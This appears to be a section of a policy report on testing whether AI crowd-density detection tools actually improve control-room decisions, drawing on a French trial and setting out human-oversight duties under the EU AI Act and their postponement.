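A tool can detect crowds accurately without improving anyone's decisions. To test whether it improves them, evaluators can show recorded events to experienced operators, with the tool for half of the recordings and without it for the other half. Each operator should see each recording only once, and the tool should fail in some of them. The evaluators then compare how many dangerous crowds operators recognise, how quickly they respond and what actions they order.

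Evaluators could also run a live comparison in which, on randomly chosen days, the software passes on only alerts above a higher emergency threshold. They would then check how often staff had already noticed the crowds behind the withheld alerts. This would address the question the French trial left open, whether staff would have noticed dangerous densities without the software. The comparison would be ethical only where normal staffing is adequate without the software.

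Evaluators need to define what counts as an action before they start. RATP claimed 62 "operational interventions" based on alerts, but the Comité d'évaluation describes the same 62 cases as referrals for a further check, a few of which led to an intervention. SNCF rated all its density alerts as relevant, although none of its seven interventions concerned density. Recording who did what, and when, would avoid such differences.

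Running competing products on the same footage would also help. Each French user could try only one, and SNCF told the senators it regretted being unable to compare several.

### What the rules require

General event-safety guidance, such as HSE's on monitoring and SGSA's on management's responsibility, applies whether or not a control room uses AI. Buying software does not transfer that responsibility to the supplier.

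The French trial also required authorised staff to confirm or reject each alert before anyone acted on it, according to the CNIL, France's data protection authority. That rule prevents automatic action, but an operator can comply with it by closing alerts out of habit.

The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, suppliers must enable the people overseeing these systems to understand their limits, notice malfunctions and stay aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether such oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a manual mentions automation bias, but needs exercises like those above to find out whether operators resist it.

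Crowd-density analysis may not count as high-risk under the Act. The Comité d'évaluation considered whether the French software was on the Act's list of law-enforcement uses, and concluded that it would probably be exempt because it only improved the result of work a person had already done. That reasoning is doubtful, because the software raised its alert before the operator looked. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not rule out high-risk status, which depends on the system's intended purpose.

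A simpler argument for the same conclusion is based on the tool's purpose. The law-enforcement uses the committee cites concern a particular person's risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim of one, whereas a density tool counts people without assessing any of them. A product that also tracked or profiled individuals could fall into a different category.

Even for high-risk systems, the duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Organisers who buy a density tool before the duties apply, or one that the Act does not class as high-risk, will have to write requirements for fault warnings, training and tests into the contract.
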